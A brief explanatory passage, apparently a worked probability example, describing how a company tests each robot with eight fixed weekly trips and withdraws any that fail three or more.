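Some changes go unnoticed, so each robot also makes eight fixed trips every week. If it fails three or more, the company takes it out of service and looks for the cause. A robot whose true success rate is still 94% would fail that many by chance in only about 1% of weeks.
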